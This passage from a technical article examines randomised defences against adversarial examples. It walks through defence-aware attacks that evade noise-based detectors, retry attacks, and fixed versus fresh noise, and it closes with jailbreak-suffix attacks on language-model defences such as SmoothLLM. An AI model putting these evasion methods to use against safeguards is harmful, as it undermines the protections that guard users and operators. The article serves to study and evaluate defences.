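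If the attacker succeeds, averaging hurts the defender. Suppose the invented detector with b = 1 and w = 2 has its threshold set for 5% false positives, and an attacker lowers an image's long-run average from 3 to 1. With one noisy copy, the detector still catches the image 9% of the time, because the noise sometimes pushes the score over the threshold. That rate falls to 6.7% with 10 copies and about 0.04% with 100.

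### Tests by the detectors' designers

Roth and colleagues designed an attack on their own noise test. At each step, the attack averaged the classifier's error over 100 noisy copies of the image, with noise drawn from the same distribution as the detector's, so that the image would keep its wrong label when noise was added. With the paper's usual 20 steps, this takes 2,000 gradient calculations per image. The detector runs the classifier on 256 copies for every type and strength of noise, so the attack does not need much more computation than the defence.

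| CIFAR-10 network | False positives, unaware attacker | Detection, unaware attacker | False positives, defence-aware attacker | Detection, defence-aware attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 0.2% | 99.1% | 4.5% | 71.4% |
| 7-layer network | 0.8% | 95.0% | 2.8% | 75.5% |
| 4-layer network | 1.4% | 93.8% | 4.1% | 81.3% |

With the WideResNet, the share of manipulated images that the test missed rose from 0.9% to 28.6%. An attacker cannot change how clean images score, so the higher false positive rates must come from different test settings. At the original false positive rate of 0.2%, the test would presumably have caught fewer than 71.4% of the attacks. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, the share of flagged inputs that are attacks falls from 4.7% to 0.16%.

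Using more copies would not recover the lost detections. Averaging 256 copies already removes nearly all the randomness, so the attack must have worked by changing the long-run averages.

Roth and colleagues call the remaining detection rates remarkably high compared with having no defence. But someone else may find a better attack, so the detection rate under a designer's own attack is only an upper limit on the rate against attackers who know about the detector. In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) reduced the test's detection rate on CIFAR-10 to 2.2% or less at a 5% false positive rate. Roth and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner's defence-aware attack on dropout detection reduced its detection rate on CIFAR-10 to 2%.

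#### Adding a test that conflicts with the first

Yu and colleagues found that their noise criterion alone was not enough to detect attacks designed to evade it. They had the attack also minimise the average change in class probabilities over many noise draws. After about 100 steps, the changes for manipulated images overlapped with those for clean images, and then became smaller.

To pass the noise test, an adversarial image must keep its wrong label under noise, so it has to lie deep inside the wrong class. Pushing it out again then takes more steps, and the detector uses the number of steps as its other criterion. The table shows detection rates on ImageNet against defence-aware PGD attacks, with every threshold set for 20% false positives.

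| Size of the attack's steps | Noise criterion | Steps to a chosen class | Combined detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |

In the last row, the noise criterion flagged 6.6% of manipulated images and 20% of clean ones, so the manipulated images had become steadier under noise than the clean ones. Averaging over more copies would only make that ordering more consistent.

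The second criterion helps because it changes what the attacker has to achieve, which extra copies cannot do, but it is far from a complete defense. Against the most effective attack tested, which is the one an attacker would choose, the combined detector caught only 49% of adversarial examples at 20% false positives and 26% at 10%. On CIFAR-10 it caught 37% and 19%. These attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.1, which often left visible distortion, but at the same limit the detector caught 91.5% of PGD attacks by an unaware attacker at 10% false positives. Yu and colleagues call their method a significant hurdle and do not claim that it stops every attacker who knows about it.

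#### Resistance that may come from a failed search

Huang and colleagues reported more resistance to such attacks. They made images that the classifier mislabelled with an average confidence of 0.97, up from 0.73. The detection rate at a 5% false-positive rate fell by about 12 percentage points, to 83.7%.

Next they averaged the classifier's gradient over noisy copies, much as Roth and colleagues did. The results were mixed, but they judged this ineffective because detection went up. Against an iterative attack, the detection rate rose from 91.2% to 96.7% on CIFAR-10 but fell from 99.6% to 94.0% on handwritten digits. Against a different attack on CIFAR-10, it fell from 99.8% to 94.4%. The iterative attack on CIFAR-10 could change each pixel value by only 0.001, compared with about 0.03 in the tests by Roth and colleagues, so it had very little room to adapt.

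Their most direct attack tried to lower the detector's score. The detector's quantiles and random noise make its gradient hard to calculate, so they estimated the slope by moving each pixel slightly up and down and running the detector again. With 50 noisy copies per score, one step on a 784-pixel digit takes about 80,000 model runs, and they tried this attack only on digits. The score also varied by about 0.018 when the image did not change. If two images differ by 0.0002 in one pixel, a random score difference of 0.018 looks like a slope of 90, which can easily hide the real slope. The detector still caught 95.6% of the manipulated images.

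This result shows that one computationally intensive search failed, which is weak evidence that there was nothing to find. Lucas and colleagues tested k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that makes a network's gradient hard to follow, with a gradient attack and with a brute-force search of small slices of the space around each image. A single run of the gradient attack found 63% of the images known to be vulnerable, while the brute-force search found 95%. On an undefended network, a single run of the gradient attack found 92%, so the defence had made many vulnerable images harder for the attack to find without making them safe.

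An attacker can also avoid using the detector's gradient. *Beware the Black-Box* points out that attacks that do not use the defended model's gradient may still work when that gradient is misleading. Huang and colleagues tested seven types of attack built on two other networks. Their detector caught at least 96% of the attacks for six of the types. For the remaining type, it caught 79% of attacks from one network and 52% from the other. But these attacks were not designed to pass the detector, so the results do not show how well it would catch attacks that were.

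### Sending the same input again

Retrying the same image requires no knowledge of the detector. Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, point out that a randomised system has no fixed set of adversarial examples, since each image only has some chance of getting through. If that chance is q on one attempt, the chance of getting through at least once in k attempts is

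1 − (1 − q)^k.

If each noisy copy gives the right verdict with probability 0.8, a majority vote over 11 copies misses a manipulated input 1.17% of the time, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 69% chance of at least one success. With 21 copies, the miss rate falls to about 0.1% per attempt, and the attacker's chance over 100 attempts falls to about 9%.

Extra copies help against this attacker. Going from 11 copies to 21 cuts the miss rate by a factor of 12, which is roughly enough to offset 12 times as many attempts.

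Those figures assume that every manipulated input has the same chance of passing. If 1.17% of them always passed and the rest never did, repeated attempts would not help. Real detectors fall between these two cases. The next table uses the invented detector with D = 3, b = 1 and w = 2, for which inputs differ in their chance of passing. Each row uses a new threshold, set to give 5% false positives.

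| Copies per attempt | Manipulated inputs that pass on one attempt | Manipulated inputs that pass at least once in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.9% | Almost 100% |
| 10 | 18.7% | About 70% |
| 25 | 12.7% | About 41% |
| 100 | 9.7% | About 21% |
| No limit | 8.8% | 8.8% |

A detector that averages over 100 copies appears close to its minimum error rate when attackers submit each input once, but repeated attempts more than double its misses. The extra misses come from inputs whose long-run averages are just above the threshold, where a little noise can change the verdict. A defender who expects retries therefore has a reason to use more copies than the single-attempt error rate would justify.

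In the threat model of Lucas and colleagues, the attacker can retry with little effort and no risk, and needs to see only the final answer. A service can make retrying much harder by suspending an account after one flagged input, but false alarms will then suspend honest users too.

### Fresh noise or fixed noise

The defender can stop retries by using the same noise patterns every time. This should weaken the defence if the noise had helped because the attacker could not predict it.

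Lucas and colleagues found in tests of randomised smoothing that fixing the noise gave PGD essentially no advantage once there were about five patterns, far fewer than the 100 used in the published method. In theory, fixed noise should be easier to attack, because the attacker can aim at the exact patterns the defender will use. The researchers concluded that the protection comes from combining answers, not from unpredictability.

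They found the same with a defence that adds noise to an image and then adjusts the image to look more typical of the training data. With one, two or five noisy copies, the fixed and fresh versions were almost equally hard to attack.

The evidence from DiffPure, which purifies images with a diffusion model, is less clear. Lucas and colleagues varied the number of noise patterns that the defence cycled through from one answer to the next:

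| Noise | Images still classified correctly under attack |
|---|---|
| One fixed pattern | 67% |
| Two patterns in turn | 83% |
| Three patterns in turn | 88% |
| Fresh noise each time | 88% |

They emphasise that one fixed pattern keeps about three quarters of the original robustness, so most of that robustness must come from the denoising. That is a fair reading, but the loss is still large, because the attack now succeeds on 33% of images instead of 12%.

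Unpredictability may not explain the difference, because a defence that alternates between two patterns is easy to predict and still recovers most of the loss. PGD takes many small steps, and a pattern that changes between steps may disrupt it. An attacker who averaged over both patterns at each step might do better. The test is also weak evidence about combining answers, because each answer came from a single pattern. A defence that voted over several fixed patterns would be a closer comparison with smoothing.

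Retries also reduce the advantage of fresh noise over a fixed noise pattern. If every image had an 88% chance of surviving each attempt, 68% would survive three attempts and 60% would survive four, while 67% would still survive with a fixed pattern. Real images differ in their chances, so the decline would be slower, but fresh noise could still do worse than a fixed pattern if the attacker retried enough times.

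#### What fixed noise costs

Errors under fixed noise are permanent, so an attacker who finds an image that passes can share it with others, and a clean image that sets off a false alarm will do so every time its owner submits it. Fixed noise also invalidates the certificate of randomised smoothing, because the proof assumes that the noisy copies are a random sample. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that the proof no longer applies when the attacker knows which copies the defender will use.

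A compromise is to give each input its own fixed noise. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, use this approach against a different threat, in which someone queries a classifier and trains a copy on its answers. Their defence alters the probabilities that the classifier returns, and one version chooses at random, once per input, whether to apply the strongest alteration. Repeating a query therefore returns the same answer and reveals nothing more. They accept that some inputs will always get wrong answers, and argue that this is better than answers that change between queries.

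The idea transfers only partly to detecting adversarial examples. If the noise depends on the exact image, changing one pixel by one step produces a new draw, so the attacker can retry with images that look identical. Using the same noise patterns for every image prevents this, but each query then gives the attacker more information about those patterns. The defender has to choose between these weaknesses, though averaging over enough copies reduces both, because the average then depends little on which patterns the defender drew.

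*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes a similar choice. The defence protects a model against attackers who use its output scores to improve an adversarial example query by query. Its designers analysed a randomised version but adopted a deterministic one, because an attacker who knew about the randomised defence could repeat each query until two different outputs appeared. This takes only a few queries when the outputs are equally likely. The designers considered varying the probabilities from region to region, but thought it generally undesirable to give inconsistent answers for the same input.

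### The case for randomness

The evidence that randomness helps is strongest for attackers who can query a model but cannot see inside it. Such an attacker changes an image slightly, compares the new output with the old one, and keeps changes that help. Fresh noise can hide the small differences that guide this search. *Beware the Black-Box* cites earlier work in which even a little random noise was enough to deter query attacks, and leaves those attacks out of its tests for that reason. Lucas and colleagues agree that randomness helps here, and recommend against it only for attackers with full knowledge of the model.

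Averaging reduces this benefit. Suppose an attacker wants to compare two images whose long-run average scores differ by 0.1, and each noisy copy's score has a standard deviation of 2. To make the difference twice its standard error, the attacker needs 3,200 single-copy scores for each image. If the detector averages 100 copies per query and returns the score, 32 queries per image are enough. The number of model runs is the same, but the defender now does the averaging that the attacker would otherwise have to do. Returning only a verdict or limiting the number of queries makes the attacker's search harder.

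Defences that stop query attacks also don't stop every attacker without inside access. *Beware the Black-Box* tested attackers who label training images by querying the defended model, train their own copy on those labels, and attack the copy. Seven of the nine defences it examined, several of them randomised, improved accuracy on attacked images by less than 25 percentage points.

Sharad and colleagues tested randomness against attackers who knew the classifier but not the defence. One defence reduced the number of colours in an image before classifying it. On ImageNet, adding random noise before this step raised accuracy on attacked images from 31% to 68%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 69% to 63%. Noise without the colour reduction did equally well. With a defence that replaced each pixel with the median of a small neighbourhood, noise lowered accuracy on both attacked and clean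 images. With another that averaged similar patches of the image, noise raised accuracy on attacked images from 57% to 69% and barely changed clean accuracy.

Sharad and colleagues also tested three randomised defences on 100 ImageNet photographs, against attackers with full knowledge of the defences. The attacks defeated all three, but took longer. Without randomness, attacks needed fewer than 20 steps to make the classifier at least 80% confident in the wrong class. With randomness, that confidence was at most 60% after 20 steps, and the hardest setting took about 140 steps to reach that level. The attacks also had to alter the images more. The researchers call the attacker's task "moderately harder" and think this may be enough where attackers have little time or can make only small changes.

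One of those defences was Cao and Gong's region-based vote. Sharad and colleagues ran it with one noisy copy instead of a majority vote, reasoning that an attacker could aim to defeat most of the copies anyway. This is the same argument as the one about averaging, but they assumed it without testing it.

Newer papers still disagree. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes another randomised defence against attackers who use a model's output scores. *Dashed Line Defense*, from a few months earlier, proposes a deterministic defence against the same threat.

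*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) tested defences against an attacker with full access to the model and the defence. The attack reduced most deterministic defences to nearly 0% robustness. Defences that randomly masked or replaced parts of the prompt, including the method behind SmoothLLM, still showed over 60% robustness when the attacker could add a suffix of 20 tokens.

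The paper expects the true robustness of the randomised defences to be quite low, although that gap alone would be a strong argument for randomness. It suggests that randomness obstructs the search, so current attacks miss many adversarial prompts that exist. If so, a better attack could remove much of the apparent advantage, as happened with the noise test for images. The paper therefore recommends reporting a certified lower limit alongside attack results, since a failed attack shows only that one search didn't find an adversarial prompt.
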